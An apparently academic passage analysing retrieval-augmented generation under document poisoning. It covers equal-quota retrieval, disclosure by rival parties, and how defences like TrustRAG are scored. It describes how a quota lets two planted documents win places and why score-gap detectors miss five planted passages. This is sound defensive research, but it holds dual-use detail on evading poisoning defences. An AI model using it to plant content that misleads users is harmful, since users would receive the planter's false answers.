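Yang and colleagues count a result as better the closer the average is to zero. This makes sense for their questions, which they chose because no answer is widely accepted, but zero would be the wrong target for a question like whether vaccines cause autism.

An equal quota discards any information that the number of documents on each side carries about which side is right. In the earlier example, 70% of documents support a claim if it is true and 30% if it is false. A reader who sees five random passages and sides with the majority will be right 84% of the time. If the system always shows two passages for and two against, the split is the same whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader who goes by the count can do no better than chance. The quota loses nothing only if selection has already made the count uninformative, for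 instance because planters can add as many documents as they like.

If the supporting passages report large trials and the opposing ones offer anecdotes, a model that weighs the strongest evidence on each side should still favour the trials. But the quota takes the highest-ranked passages, which may not contain the strongest evidence, so a side with a hundred good studies could be represented by two mediocre ones.

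A quota can even make it easier to plant documents. Suppose 95 honest documents support a claim and none oppose it. In an ordinary search, two planted documents against the claim would have to outrank almost all the others to reach the top five. With the quota, they only need to reach the top fifty to get two of the five places.

The objection therefore holds for questions with lopsided evidence. Yang and colleagues tested no such questions, so the size of the distortion is unknown. One possible remedy is to keep places for both sides but also tell the model what share of the whole candidate pool supports each side. CESS tries to estimate this kind of average. That estimate would also need protection from planted documents.

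### Opponents with something to prove

Another reason to reserve places for both sides applies even when the evidence is unequal. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, show that rivals can bring out all the relevant evidence for a reader who never thinks about motives. This holds when the parties know all the evidence, can prove any of it or keep quiet, and every mistaken conclusion is worse for at least one of them than the right one. The party that is worse off will reveal whatever corrects the mistake, so no mistaken conclusion can last.

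In the example of the ten coin flips, a speaker who wants the reader to believe in a heads bias reports the three heads, and a rival who wants the opposite reports the seven tails. The reader only has to count the reported flips to reach the correct ratio of 1/16. Counting only the first speaker's flips would have given a ratio of 8.

Competition isn't enough if both rivals benefit from the same mistake. Two companies that sell the same type of drug compete for patients, but both may prefer that nobody hears about a side effect their products share. An invented concept has no natural opponent. The argument also requires evidence that readers can check, because otherwise the rivals may both make things up. Rewarding checkable content, as Xu and colleagues propose, would bring search closer to the conditions that Milgrom and Roberts assume.

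Their reader also sees everything the parties reveal, while the user of a search system sees only a few passages. Suppose one side publishes 95 pages and the other five, and the search returns five of these pages at random. All five will come from the larger side 77% of the time, and the reader will then see none of the smaller side's evidence, even if that side has disclosed all of it. Reserving places for each side in the results solves this problem, because one page can hold everything a side has to show, and repeating the other side's evidence on 95 pages doesn't make it stronger. But the system should fill those places with each side's most informative page, which may not be the one that best matches the query.

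### Counting what a defence breaks

Most tests of defences report the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026) show in *Prevented is Not Protected* how much this rate can leave out. They recorded four answers to each question, with and without planted documents and, in each case, with and without the defence. The defences included their own adaptations of TrustRAG and RobustRAG, and Llama 3 8B wrote the answers.

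Without a defence, 60 of 100 responses to HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each contained the planter's false answer. TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 of these responses but introduced it into 20 that had not contained it, so the total stayed at 60. If only the prevented attacks were counted, TrustRAG would appear to have stopped a third of them. When no passages were planted, it increased the number of responses containing the same false answer by 12.

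Most of TrustRAG's apparent harm in the attacked cases came from the scoring. Dahal and Xiong read the 20 answers into which TrustRAG had introduced the false answer and found that 14 mentioned it only to question or reject it. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, endorsements fell from 35 without a defence to 11 with TrustRAG. TrustRAG therefore looks either useless or very effective, depending on how the same answers are scored. Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

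The number of planted passages can affect how well a defence appears to work just as much. Two detectors that look for unusual gaps or spread in the retrieval scores each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA with one planted passage. With five, they caught none of 96. A single planted passage probably stands out because of its high score, whereas five that fill the list all score highly, so none stands out.

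A defence can also lower the attack success rate by making answers vaguer or refusing to answer. On 200 ordinary questions from Natural Questions, the judge marked 92 undefended answers correct. With the adapted RobustRAG, it marked the answers to 56 of those 92 questions correct and 17 wrong, and couldn't decide about the other 19. With TrustRAG, it couldn't decide about 139 of the 200 answers, so Dahal and Xiong leave open whether that defence preserves useful answers. These figures are rough because human reviewers often disagreed with the judge about correctness.

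Whether such losses are worth accepting depends on how often planting happens. If a defence costs *c* points of accuracy on ordinary questions and gains *g* points on targeted ones, it improves accuracy overall only if the share of targeted questions is above

*c* / (*c* + *g*)

On Natural Questions, Tan and colleagues found that PRA-RAG reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy on ordinary questions from 61% to 60% and raised it on targeted ones from 26% to 62%. The defence therefore improves Mistral's overall accuracy if more than 2.7% of questions are targeted. For Vicuna 7B, accuracy fell from 67% to 53% on ordinary questions and rose from 31% to 49% on targeted ones, so more than 44% would have to be targeted. These thresholds would be lower if a planter's answer did more harm than an ordinary mistake. An operator could also avoid much of the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions by using the defence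 only for the kinds of question people have a reason to target.
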